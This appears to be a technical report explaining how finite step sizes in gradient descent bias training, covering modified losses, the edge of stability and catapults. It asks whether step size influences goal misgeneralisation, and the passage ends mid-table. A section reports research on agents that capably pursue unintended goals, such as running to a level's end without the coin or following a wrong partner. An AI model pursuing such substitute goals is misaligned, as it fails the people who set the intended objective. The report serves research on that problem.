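# The implicit bias of finite step sizes in gradient descent, and whether it shapes the goals that models learn

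## What do gradient descent, gradient flow and "learned goal" mean here?

Gradient descent is the basic algorithm for training neural networks. It starts with random values for a network's parameters and changes them in many steps, each in the direction that most steeply reduces the network's error on its training data. An engineer chooses a step size, which scales these changes. Mathematicians often study an idealised version called gradient flow, in which the parameters follow a smooth path instead of moving in steps. The two don't always end in the same place. The implicit bias of finite step sizes is the part of the outcome that comes from moving in steps. It is a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that nobody wrote into the training objective. The mathematics of this tendency is fairly well developed, but far fewer experiments test whether it affects a system's behaviour,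 and in particular which goal the system ends up pursuing.

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they form a vector θ. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the model does on the training data with parameters θ. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss along each parameter and points in the direction of steepest increase. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and describes its curvature. The sharpness is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) use "sharpness" this way in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, and warn that other researchers have used the word for other quantities.

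Gradient descent with step size η (the learning rate) repeats one update:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η∇L(θₙ)

Gradient flow is the differential equation

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

The loss can never rise along gradient flow, because its rate of change is −‖∇L‖², which is zero or negative. Under gradient descent, the loss can rise.

Gradient descent approximates gradient flow using Euler's method, the simplest numerical way to solve a differential equation. Following the flow exactly for a time η would require adding up the negative gradient at every point along the path. Euler's method computes the gradient only at the start and treats it as constant for the whole interval, which gives the gradient descent update. Rosca (2023), in *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training*, derives the update this way and calls the gap between the two paths discretisation drift. She also points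 out that gradient flow is limited as a model of training mainly because η does not appear in its equation, so it cannot account for anything that depends on η.

Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, put the error of a single gradient descent step, relative to gradient flow, at order η², where η is the step size. Training for a time T (step size multiplied by number of steps) takes T/η steps, so under mild conditions the errors add up to something of order η. For logistic regression, *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that the two paths never differ by more than ½MηT, where M is an upper bound on the sharpness and η is at most 1/M. The loss in logistic regression is convex, so steps this small do not magnify earlier errors. Neural network losses are generally not convex, and two paths that differ slightly early in training can end far apart.

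### One parameter, three step sizes

The smallest useful example has a single parameter and the loss L = ½λθ², where λ is the curvature (here also the sharpness). The gradient is λθ, so each step gives

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − ηλθₙ = (1 − ηλ)θₙ

and after n steps θₙ = (1 − ηλ)ⁿθ₀. Gradient flow started from the same point gives θ(t) = e^(−λt)θ₀, which shrinks towards zero and never crosses it. With λ = 10 and a start at θ = 1, three choices of η behave quite differently:

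| Step size η | Factor per step, 1 − ηλ | Gradient flow's factor over the same time | First values of θ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 | smooth decay |
| 0.15 | −0.5 | 0.22 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.13 | oscillating decay |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 0.12 | 1, −1.1, 1.21, −1.33 | divergence |

At η = 0.02 the steps follow the gradient flow closely. At η = 0.15 every step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than it started. At η = 0.21 every step overshoots and lands farther away.

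The iterates shrink only if |1 − ηλ| < 1, which means 0 < ηλ < 2, or λ < 2/η. With λ = 10, the critical step size is 0.2, where θ alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Oscillation begins at a smaller step size, once ηλ exceeds 1.

With many parameters, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a quadratic whose curvatures are 20 and 1. A step size of 0.09 converges in both directions. At a step size of 0.11, the threshold 2/η is about 18, so the iterates converge in the shallow direction but diverge in the steep one, and the run as a whole diverges. The largest eigenvalue therefore determines whether the run is stable, which is why it has its own name, sharpness. A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so 2/η marks only where the local quadratic approximation becomes unstable and does not determine what the network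 does beyond that point.

### Implicit bias

The quadratic has one minimum, so gradient descent ends at θ = 0 for every step size at which it converges. Step size can affect where training ends only if the loss has more than one minimum, as it usually does in modern networks. They have more parameters than training examples, and many parameter settings fit the data equally well. Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that most of these solutions do badly on new data, yet training often finds ones that do well. Many researchers therefore believe that gradient-based training is biased toward some solutions over others.

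*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, defines implicit bias as a preference that comes from the algorithm, the initialisation, the parameterisation and the training path, even when the objective contains no explicit penalty. Many papers call it implicit regularisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that "bias" is the better term because regularisation normally sacrifices some fit to the data, whereas here the preference only determines which of the perfectly fitting models is chosen.

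Implicit bias does not require finite steps. For example, with two parameters and the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1 is a perfect solution. The loss always has the same slope in both parameters, so training changes them by the same amount, and a run from (0, 0) ends at (½, ½), the solution closest to the origin. Gradient flow and gradient descent both end there, for any step size η at which gradient descent converges.

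This is no longer true when the model multiplies its parameters instead of adding them. Barrett and Dherin studied the model f(x) = abx with a single training example, x = 1 and y = 0.6, which every pair with ab = 0.6 fits exactly. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant throughout training. If r = ab − 0.6 is the current error, a gradient descent step of size η replaces a by a − ηrb and b by b − ηra, which multiplies a² − b² by (1 − η²r²). Moderate steps therefore shrink the gap between a² and b². From one of the paper's starting points, a = 2.8 and b = 3.5, the flow ends near (0.28, 2.12), while gradient descent with η = 0.025 ends near (0.30, 2.02). This modest shift is consistent with Barrett and Dherin's finding that larger steps lead to solutions with a smaller norm. They explain it by a modified loss that the discrete steps follow more closely than the original one.

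However, both end points compute the same function, 0.6x, so the step size has changed the weights but not the behaviour.

Whether this holds for richer models is an open question for most of deep learning, but theorists have exact results for some simplified networks. They already knew that in one class, deep linear diagonal networks, gradient flow from a small initialisation reaches almost sparse solutions (most entries near zero). *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) extends the analysis to discrete steps and quantifies how the step size influences the bias.

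### What else changes with the learning rate

In practice, we can learn little about discretisation by comparing runs at high and low learning rates, because changing the learning rate also changes two other things.

One is the amount of training. In the quadratic with λ = 10, ten steps at η = 0.02 bring θ from 1 to 0.107, and ten steps at η = 0.04 bring it to 0.006. Most of this difference arises because the second run covers twice the training time. After five steps at η = 0.04, when the training times match, θ is 0.078, compared with 0.107 for the first run and 0.135 for gradient flow.

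The other is noise from estimating the gradient. Engineers rarely compute the gradient on all the training data, and instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it at each step from a small random sample called a minibatch. If the error in that estimate has variance σ²/B for a minibatch of B examples, a step of size η adds η²σ²/B to the variance of the parameters. Over a training time T, which takes T/η steps, this adds up to roughly ησ²T/B, if we treat the errors as independent and ignore curvature. So a larger η adds more noise over the same training time. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) makes the related point that gradient flow leaves out both the finite step size and the sampling noise, and that neither is a small correction in practice.

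Engineers often raise the batch size in proportion to the learning rate, which keeps η/B fixed. By the estimate above, this holds the accumulated noise steady. It also keeps the training time per pass through the data the same, since bigger batches mean fewer steps. However, *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) notes that under this rule the finite-step corrections still depend on the learning rate and on how the data are split into batches.

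To isolate the effect of discretisation, an experimenter has to hold the data, architecture, initialisation and training time fixed, and remove minibatch noise by computing every gradient on the full dataset. Keeping the training time fixed means that if η falls tenfold, the number of steps must rise tenfold. If the learning rate varies during a run, the sum of the step sizes must match across runs. When memory is limited, the full gradient can still be computed exactly. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes processing the data in batches and adding up their gradients before taking a step. Each step then takes more computation, because it needs a pass through all the data.

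Even with equal training time, two runs may have reached different losses, and when they stop affects which solutions they reach. Barrett and Dherin concede that stopping time is itself an unavoidable form of implicit regularisation. They repeated their comparison at an equal number of steps, at equal training time and at the point of best test accuracy, to check that their result did not depend on one convention. Few experiments on learning rates are controlled this carefully, and the rest cannot separate the effect of finite steps from the effects of noise or longer training.

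### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation has two founding papers. One of them, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its best-known agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. In new levels with the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end. The paper calls the reward that the designers chose the intended objective, and the reward that the agent appears to optimise in the new situation its behavioural objective. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent still acts capably and appears to optimise its behavioural objective, but scores badly on the intended one. In the formal version, the test is whether the agent's actions are better explained by a mixture of reward-seeking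 agents than by a mixture of policies with no goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) widened the definition to any learning system and added the condition that the system must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise the failure is one of ability. One of the paper's agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of ability. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still navigated well, but it followed the partner and collected repeated penalties. Only the second case is goal misgeneralisation. The reward was correct in both cases, which distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from specification gaming, where a system exploits a poor choice of reward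 (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*).

In this literature, "goal" describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. They state that the system need not represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it. This report uses "learned goal" in the same sense, to mean what a system competently brings about in new situations, with no claim about inner experience. Several goals may be consistent with everything a system does during training, and only its behaviour in a new situation can distinguish them.

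That makes goal misgeneralisation similar to the tie between equally good solutions. Shah and colleagues describe two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, that both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. They attribute which one is learned to the model's inductive biases and to chance, such as the random initialisation. Langosco and colleagues likewise expect the outcome to depend mostly on the biases of the model and the training algorithm. The step size is part of the algorithm, so it may also affect which goal is learned. In practice the tie may be only approximate, because the training data sometimes contain hints that favour the intended goal.

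Suppose a model with parameters θ₁ pursues the intended goal, a model with parameters θ₂ pursues a substitute, and both fit the training data equally well. Does changing the step size η affect how often training arrives at θ₂ instead of θ₁, if the data, architecture, training time and set of random initialisations are held fixed and minibatch noise is removed?

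## Which loss does gradient descent follow when its steps are small?

When its steps are small, gradient descent stays closer to gradient flow on a slightly altered loss than to gradient flow on L itself. The altered loss, called the modified loss, is

L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖²

When its steps are small, gradient descent follows a modified loss, which is the original loss plus a penalty on steep slopes. The penalty grows with the step size. Barrett and Dherin call its effect implicit gradient regularisation. They found it with backward error analysis, a method that numerical analysts developed decades earlier for quite different problems.

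### Backward error analysis

A computer that solves a differential equation in discrete steps makes errors. Researchers usually ask how far the numerical solution is from the true one. Backward error analysis instead looks for a different equation, called the modified equation, whose exact solution passes through the points the computer calculated. *Modified Differential Equations* (Chartier, Hairer and Vilmart, 2007) traces the idea to James Wilkinson, who introduced it in 1960 for numerical linear algebra. Researchers applied it to differential equations only once they became interested in how numerical solutions behave over very long times, and they developed a rigorous theory in the 1990s.

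The method is useful for studying simulations of mechanical systems. A frictionless mechanical system conserves energy, but many step-by-step simulations of one slowly gain or lose it. Simulation methods called symplectic nearly avoid this. Chartier and colleagues explain that the modified equation of a symplectic method describes the motion of a slightly different mechanical system, which also has a conserved energy. Mathematicians can therefore apply what they know about such systems to the simulation.

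The standard account is the chapter *Backward Error Analysis and Structure Preservation* in Hairer, Wanner and Lubich's textbook on numerical integration (2002). Barrett and Dherin applied the argument, as given in a later edition, to gradient descent. To their knowledge, nobody had used it before to study the implicit bias of a training algorithm. The question for gradient descent is whether the modified equation still descends a loss, whereas in mechanics it was whether the equation still conserves an energy.

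### Deriving the correction

Write f(θ) = −∇L(θ), so that gradient flow is dθ/dt = f(θ) and one gradient descent step goes from θ to θ + ηf(θ). Now suppose that a better description of the steps has the form

dθ/dt = f(θ) + ηf₁(θ)

where f₁ is unknown. We want to choose f₁ so that following this equation for a time η ends as close as possible to where one step ends.

A Taylor expansion gives the position after a time η:

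θ(η) = θ + η(dθ/dt) + (η²/2)(d²θ/dt²) + O(η³)

The first derivative is f + ηf₁, by assumption. The chain rule gives the second derivative as f′f + O(η), where f′ is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. Substituting both and collecting powers of η gives

θ(η) = θ + ηf + η²(f₁ + ½f′f) + O(η³)

The gradient descent step is θ + ηf, with no η² term. The two agree up to order η² only if the bracket is zero, so

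f₁ = −½f′f

Since f = −∇L, the matrix f′ is −∇²L, the negative of the Hessian. The two minus signs cancel in f′f, which leaves

f₁ = −½∇²L∇L

This is itself a gradient, because the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2∇²L∇L. Therefore f₁ = −¼∇‖∇L‖², and the modified equation becomes

dθ/dt = −∇(L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²)

After one step, gradient descent is a distance of order η³ from the modified flow, compared with order η² from gradient flow.

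Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the same formula in a way that makes the factor of ½ easier to understand. They divide the time η into n tiny steps. Each step after the first uses a gradient that all the earlier steps have slightly changed. Each of the n(n−1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later step contributes (η/n)²f′f, so the total approaches ½η²f′f as n grows. A single large step omits this contribution because it uses the starting gradient throughout.

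The sign of the correction follows from how the slope changes during a step. In a direction where the loss curves upward, the slope weakens on the way down, but gradient descent keeps using the starting slope, so it moves farther than the flow would. Where the loss curves downward, the slope gets steeper along the way, so gradient descent falls short of the flow.

The one-parameter quadratic L = ½λθ² provides a check. Its gradient is λθ, so the modified loss is ½λ(1 + ηλ/2)θ², and the modified flow decays at the rate λ(1 + ηλ/2). With λ = 10 and η = 0.02, this rate is 11. Each step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 0.8 and covers 0.02 units of training time, so its decay rate is −ln(0.8)/0.02, or about 11.16.

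| | Decay rate | θ after 1 step | θ after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η = 0.02 | 11.16 | 0.8000 | 0.1074 |
| Modified flow | 11 | 0.8025 | 0.1108 |
| Gradient flow | 10 | 0.8187 | 0.1353 |

The errors also shrink at the expected rate. Halving η to 0.01 cuts the one-step error of gradient flow roughly fourfold, from 0.0187 to 0.0048, and that of the modified flow almost eightfold, from 0.0025 to 0.0003.

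### What the penalty does

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, which includes every minimum. If two parameter settings both fit the data perfectly, the modified loss is therefore the same at both, even if one lies in a sharp valley and the other in a flat one. Barrett and Dherin also prove that every local minimum of a non-negative loss is still a local minimum of the modified loss. They conclude that, in the range of step sizes where the analysis holds, implicit gradient regularisation does not help gradient descent escape from a local minimum.

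The penalty bends the path that gradient descent takes to a minimum. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with curvature λᵢ, it multiplies the speed of descent by 1 + ηλᵢ/2, so descent speeds up more in directions of higher curvature. When the minima form a curve or a surface, the changed path can end at a different minimum.

The two-parameter model f(x) = abx, with x = 1 and y = 0.6, shows how this works. Its modified loss is

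L̃ = L × (1 + (η/2)(a² + b²))

The loss L is zero on the curve ab = 0.6, so the modified loss L̃ is zero there too. Away from the curve, among points with equal L, L̃ is lower where the parameters are smaller. This adds a pull of −ηLθ towards the origin, which disappears as the model comes to fit its data. Both the modified flow and the discrete steps shrink a² − b² at the rate ηr², where r = ab − 0.6 is the current error.

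From the starting point (2.8, 3.5), the modified flow for η = 0.025 ends near (0.29, 2.05), which accounts for roughly 70% of the shift from gradient flow's end point to gradient descent's. Most of the rest comes from the first few steps. The sharpness λ is about 29 at the starting point, so ηλ is about 0.7, and a correction derived for small steps is only approximate there. The sharpness at the end point is about 4.6 for gradient flow and 4.2 for gradient descent, so the larger steps lead to a slightly flatter minimum.

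Barrett and Dherin prove that the penalty lowers the slope locally. They predict, but do not prove, that this adds up over a whole run to a bias toward flat minima. They also point out that the prediction fails on some loss surfaces, such as one where all the minima are equally flat.

For a squared-error loss, the penalty can be written in terms of the training examples. If εᵢ is the model's error on example i, and L is the sum of the squared errors, then

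(η/4)‖∇L‖² = η Σᵢⱼ εᵢεⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here K(xᵢ, xⱼ), the neural tangent kernel, is the dot product of the gradients of the model's output at the two examples. It measures how much a parameter change that alters the output on one example also alters the output on the other. The penalty weights each pair by the product of the model's current errors on the two examples, so examples that the model already fits contribute little. The step size can therefore influence training through this penalty only while the model still gets some of its training data wrong.

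### Barrett and Dherin's experiments

Barrett and Dherin tested their predictions on image classifiers. In the main experiment, they trained five-layer fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, varying the number of units per layer from 50 to 1,600 and the step size from 0.0005 to 0.5. They kept only the networks that classified every training image correctly, which excluded runs that diverged and runs too slow to learn the task. They compared the networks at the point where each reached its best test accuracy.

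Barrett and Dherin measured R, the squared gradient norm divided by the number of parameters m, for each network. R was smaller at larger step sizes, as predicted, and networks with smaller R tended to make fewer errors on the test images. R was also smaller in larger networks, which they take to mean that larger networks have more implicit regularisation. But m enters their formula only because they chose to write the penalty as (ηm/4)R. The m cancels, leaving η/4 times the squared gradient norm. Dividing by m also makes R smaller in a larger network unless the squared gradient norm grows at least as fast as m.

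They also tested how well the trained networks withstood damage by multiplying every parameter by 1 plus random Gaussian noise, at noise levels up to 300% of the parameter's original size. Networks trained with larger steps lost less accuracy under this noise, and the loss surface around them stayed shallower. They then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Using five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.2, they found the same pattern for step size, gradient norm and test accuracy.

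In the comparison at equal training time, the runs with large steps took far fewer steps and saw the data far fewer times. After a long enough training time, the ratio of R to the loss was still smaller for larger step sizes. A ratio is a sensible measure because the gradient shrinks during any successful run, whatever the step size.

This control is useful but not decisive, because the runs with larger steps had also reached a lower loss at the same training time. These networks were trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Once such a network classifies its training data correctly, its gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to the loss, so the ratio of the squared gradient to the loss falls as the loss falls. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how far each run had reduced the loss rather than which path it took.

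Minibatch noise is the other complication, because the runs matched for training time used minibatches of 32 images. Barrett and Dherin also trained networks with 400 units per layer on the full dataset at every step, which removes this noise, and found the same relationship between step size, gradient norm and test accuracy. However, they compared those networks at their best test accuracy, not after equal training time. Both sets of results agree with the theory, but they do not measure how much of the effect comes from discretisation alone.

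### Adding the penalty explicitly

A more direct test is to keep the step size small and add the penalty to the loss explicitly, which separates the penalty's effect from everything else that a larger learning rate changes. If large steps help because they implicitly penalise the gradient, the explicit penalty should help in the same way.

Barrett and Dherin did this first in the two-parameter model, using a penalty as strong as the one implied by a step size of 1, at which plain gradient descent would diverge. With the explicit penalty and tiny steps, training went to the flattest part of the curve of solutions, where the parameters are smallest. They also report that stronger penalties gave a lower test error on the point x = 0.5, y = 0.6. That improvement must come from models that had not quite finished fitting the training example, because every model that fits it perfectly has ab =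 0.6 and so outputs 0.3 at x = 0.5.

In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the explicit penalty raised test accuracy by more than 12%. Barrett and Dherin describe this as an initial demonstration and use it to check their account. If the penalty had not helped when added by hand, it would be hard to believe that it caused the benefit of large steps. But the result does not show that it did, because a penalty can improve test accuracy without being the reason that large steps improve it.

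Smith and colleagues ran a sharper test by comparing the best penalty strength with the best step size. They trained a Wide-ResNet, a ResNet with wider layers, on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 passes through the data, with a constant learning rate, minibatches of 32 images and no momentum. Because minibatch training has its own modified loss, they penalized the gradients of the individual minibatches. They scaled the penalty's adjustable coefficient, μ, so that it plays the role of η in the implicit penalty. According to the theory, the best μ in training with small steps should then be about the same as the best η in ordinary training.

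In ordinary training, the step size with the highest test accuracy was 2⁻⁶, or about 0.016. With the step size fixed at 2⁻⁹, about 0.002, test accuracy rose and then fell as the penalty's coefficient μ increased, peaking at the same value, μ = 2⁻⁶. The explicit penalty also removed most of the advantage of large steps. Without it, the best step size for test accuracy was 16 times larger than the best one for training accuracy. With μ = 2⁻⁶, a step size of 2⁻⁸ was best for both.

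In the runs with the penalty, the step size and the number of steps were the same for every value of μ, so the improvement cannot come from longer training, which it could when the learning rate was raised. These runs are therefore the best evidence that a penalty of the predicted form and roughly the predicted size can reproduce the benefit of larger steps, though they have several weaknesses. The match is only precise to within a factor of two, the spacing of the grid. Smith and colleagues took the highest test accuracy that each run reached and averaged the best five of seven runs at each setting. They also warn that the networks may not have fully converged, especially at small learning rates. Since the penalty included the variation between minibatches, the experiment does not test the full-batch penalty by itself.

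All of these experiments measured accuracy on test images from the same collection as the training images. None measured what a network does on inputs where two rules that both fit the training data would give different answers.

### Limits of the modified loss

The derivation keeps one correction and drops the rest. The full modified equation has a further term for every power of η:

dθ/dt = f + ηf₁ + η²f₂ + η³f₃ + …

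This series usually diverges. In *The life-span of backward error analysis for numerical integrators*, Hairer and Lubich note that a rigorous analysis has to cut it off somewhere, and they study how the cut affects the approximation over long times. Barrett and Dherin apply one of these results to gradient descent. If the step size is below a threshold, cutting the series at the best point gives a flow exponentially close to the discrete steps. The threshold is proportional to R/M, where R is now the radius of a region around the starting point and M is the largest gradient size in that region. However, the best place to cut may come after several terms, so the theorem does not guarantee that the first correction is enough. Barrett and Dherin could not calculate the range of step sizes for which it is enough in a real network, but they argue from their experiments that this range overlaps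 substantially with the step sizes engineers normally use.

The theorem also assumes that the gradient is analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series near every point. Smith and colleagues make the same assumption. But Barrett and Dherin's MNIST networks used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the loss has kinks where its derivatives jump. The derivation still works in any region without a kink, but the theorem does not cover a path that crosses one. For these networks, the theory is a well-motivated approximation, and experiments have to measure its accuracy.

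Errors also build up from step to step. As with gradient flow, the total error is one order larger than the error of a single step, so the modified flow's error over a whole run is of order η² under mild conditions. In the quadratic example, halving the step size to 0.01 and doubling the number of steps to 20 cuts the modified flow's final error by a factor of almost four, from 0.0034 to 0.0009. The quadratic is an easy case because it is convex and does not magnify early errors as a neural network's loss can.

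Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability*, explain that general bounds on this error are hard to obtain because it depends on the shape of the loss. They mention one bound, from Elkabetz and Cohen, on the distance between gradient descent and ordinary gradient flow. That bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian along the path. They had no comparable bound for their own more accurate, modified flow in deep networks, so they measured the errors directly. The modified flow described gradient descent better than gradient flow did, but a substantial gap remained.

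A more basic problem appears with the next term. Rosca and colleagues derive it as

η²f₂ = −η²(⅓(∇²L)²∇L + (1/12)∇Lᵀ(∇³L)∇L)

where ∇³L is the array of third derivatives. The first correction turned out to be a gradient, which is why there is a modified loss at all. This one generally is not. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, make the general point that not every flow found by backward error analysis can be written as descent on a loss.

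The two-parameter model is a counterexample. A field with components F_a and F_b is the gradient of some function only if ∂F_a/∂b = ∂F_b/∂a. For the η² term in this model, with r = ab − 0.6 as before, the two sides differ by η²r(a⁴ − b⁴)/3, so they are equal only if the model already fits its data (r = 0) or if a² = b². So no modified loss reproduces this model's steps to this accuracy. Barrett and Dherin list formulae for higher corrections in an appendix, but they derive them by assuming that every correction is a gradient.

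The modified equation of a symplectic method keeps the structure of a mechanical system in every term, but the modified equation of gradient descent generally describes descent on a loss only through the first correction. The modified loss is therefore a good guide to the direction in which small steps bend the path, but gradient descent does not exactly minimise it.

There is a way to keep a loss, at a price. Rosca and Deisenroth observe that matching a single step determines the correction only at θ₀, the point where that step begins. One can therefore hold one of the two gradients in the penalty fixed at its starting value. The modified loss for that step becomes

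L(θ) + (η/2)∇L(θ)·∇L(θ₀)

which has the same order of error, η³. They use this freedom to construct modified losses in cases where the standard method does not give one. The price is that the loss changes at every step, so it no longer describes a single preference that holds throughout training.

Finally, the series needs more than smoothness. On the quadratic, the decay rate from the full series is

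λ(1 + ηλ/2 + (ηλ)²/3 + (ηλ)³/4 + …)

With λ = 10 and η = 0.02, the successive approximations are 10, 11, 11.13 and 11.15, which approach the true value of 11.16. Rosca and colleagues show that the corresponding series for a general loss diverges once the sharpness exceeds 1/η. In the quadratic, the steps also begin to overshoot the minimum at that sharpness. The networks that Cohen and colleagues studied typically train with a sharpness near 2/η, twice that limit, where adding terms no longer improves the approximation.

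## What happens when the steps are too large for that analysis?

Once a step lands on the far side of a minimum, adding more terms to the modified equation does not help. On the one-parameter quadratic, the whole series adds up to a known function, and Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Rod Flow*, use it to find where the method breaks down. Each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. A flow with a constant rate multiplies θ by e raised to that rate, so the rate per step has to be

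log(1 − ηλ) = −ηλ − (ηλ)²/2 − (ηλ)³/3 − …

But 1 − ηλ is negative once ηλ exceeds 1, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. With λ = 10 and η = 0.15, each step multiplies θ by −0.5. The logarithm of −0.5 is about −0.69 + πi. The imaginary part represents a half turn through the complex plane at every step, which a real parameter cannot make.

No other formula for the flow would fix this. The velocity of a one-dimensional flow depends only on θ, so the flow always moves in the same direction at any given point. The iterates go from 1 to −0.5 and then back to 0.25, so a flow through them would have to cross the points between −0.5 and 0.25 first leftward and then rightward.

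Every second iterate does lie on a smooth curve, because two steps together multiply θ by (1 − ηλ)², which is positive. The models later in this section build on this by describing the slowly moving centre of the oscillation and leaving out the jumps from side to side.

### The edge of stability

None of this would matter much if sharpness stayed low during training, as classical theory assumes. If the sharpness never exceeds M, the descent lemma guarantees that each step lowers the loss by at least η(1 − ηM/2)‖∇L‖². This bound guarantees a decrease only if η is below 2/M.

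In 2021, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues reported that neural networks routinely leave this safe range. They trained networks with full-batch gradient descent and tracked the sharpness. It rose during training, which they called progressive sharpening, until it reached 2/η, the point beyond which gradient descent diverges on a quadratic. The sharpness then hovered around that value, while the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability and found it across architectures, datasets and step sizes.

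Regis and Chewi reproduced it in three small networks, all trained with a squared-error loss:

| Network | Parameters | Training data | η | 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 156,710 | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.025 | 80 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 5,938 | 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 0.05 | 40 |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 492,273 | 1,000 sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews | 0.01 | 200 |

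Regis and Chewi divide a gradient descent run with large steps into three phases. At first the loss falls smoothly and gradient flow is a good approximation. When the sharpness first reaches 2/η, the loss and the gradient spike and fluctuate. Later the oscillation becomes regular. Regis and Chewi ran gradient descent for 20,000 to 27,000 steps to get past the second phase, then started gradient flow from the same point. The sharpness stayed at about 2/η under gradient descent but kept rising under gradient flow. They add that nobody has explained why the sharpness rises to 2/η.

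### Self-stabilisation

Why don't the iterates diverge? Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the answer in the third-order term of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. Suppose the iterates bounce around a centre θ̄ along the sharpest direction, a unit vector u, and are currently a distance s from the centre. Then the gradient is approximately

∇L(θ̄ + su) ≈ ∇L(θ̄) + sλu + ½s²∇λ

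where λ is the sharpness at the centre and ∇λ is the direction in which it rises fastest.

The term sλu causes the oscillation. Each step flips the sign of s and multiplies its size by ηλ − 1. If the sharpness is 1% above 2/η, that factor is 1.02, and the oscillation doubles in size in about 35 steps.

The last term limits the growth. When s changes sign, sλu changes sign too, so its effects nearly cancel over two steps. But s² is always positive, so the effects of ½s²∇λ add up. Each step therefore also moves the parameters by (η/2)s² times −∇λ, towards lower sharpness. As the oscillation grows, this push strengthens until the sharpness drops below 2/η. The oscillation then shrinks, which weakens the push. Progressive sharpening raises the sharpness again, and the cycle repeats.

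A two-parameter loss from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, shows the cycle at work:

L(x, y) = ½(y + x)x² − ε(x + y)

With a small ε, this loss has a long valley near x = 0, where the sharpness is approximately y. The loss falls slowly as y increases, so training moves along the valley toward higher sharpness. Each gradient descent step changes y by η(ε − x²/2). With Berthier's values of η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, y rises by about 0.003 per step while x is close to zero. When y passes 2/η, about 6.67, x starts to alternate in sign and grow in magnitude. Once |x| exceeds about 0.14, x²/2 is larger than ε and y falls. After some fluctuation, gradient descent settles near y = 6.67, whereas gradient flow would continue along the valley forever.

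Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, write the loop for a general loss as two equations, with t counting steps and s now standing for the size of the oscillation:

ds/dt = (ηλ − 2)s

dλ/dt = r − (η/2)cs²

Here r is the rate at which descending the loss raises the sharpness, and c is ‖∇λ‖². The equations resemble the predator-prey equations from ecology, with the oscillation as predator and excess sharpness as prey. Over one cycle, λ averages 2/η and s² averages 2r/(ηc). In Berthier's example, r is ηε and c is 1, so the average s² is 2ε, which gives the 0.14 above.

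On some losses, the oscillation stays bounded even though its centre doesn't move. The quadratic with λ = 10 diverged at η = 0.21. Subtracting ¼θ⁴ from that loss makes it flatten away from the minimum, and iterates that start at θ = 1 then shrink towards a steady alternation between about 0.69 and −0.69. At that amplitude, the flattening exactly offsets the excess curvature at the minimum. Adding ¼θ⁴ instead makes the loss steepen away from the minimum, and the iterates diverge. Regis and Chewi, who analyse both cases in *Rod Flow*, expect flattening to be typical near the minima of real losses. Self-stabilisation therefore depends on the shape of the loss, and no general theorem guarantees it.

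### The catapult effect

Sharpness can also exceed 2/η at the very start of training. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz and colleagues (2020) described the result as a catapult, in which the loss shoots up, the parameters leave the sharp region, and training then settles somewhere flatter. Regis and Chewi attribute the catapult and the spikes at the edge of stability to the same mechanism. A sharp starting point causes one large catapult, while progressive sharpening repeatedly pushes the sharpness over the threshold.

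A catapult can occur in the two-parameter model f(x) = abx, which must satisfy ab = 0.6. In one example, gradient descent starts at a = 0.1 and b = 5 with a step size of η = 0.1. This starting point is close to a minimum whose sharpness, 25, exceeds 2/η = 20.

| Step | Error, ab − 0.6 | Loss | a² + b² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.005 | 25.0 |
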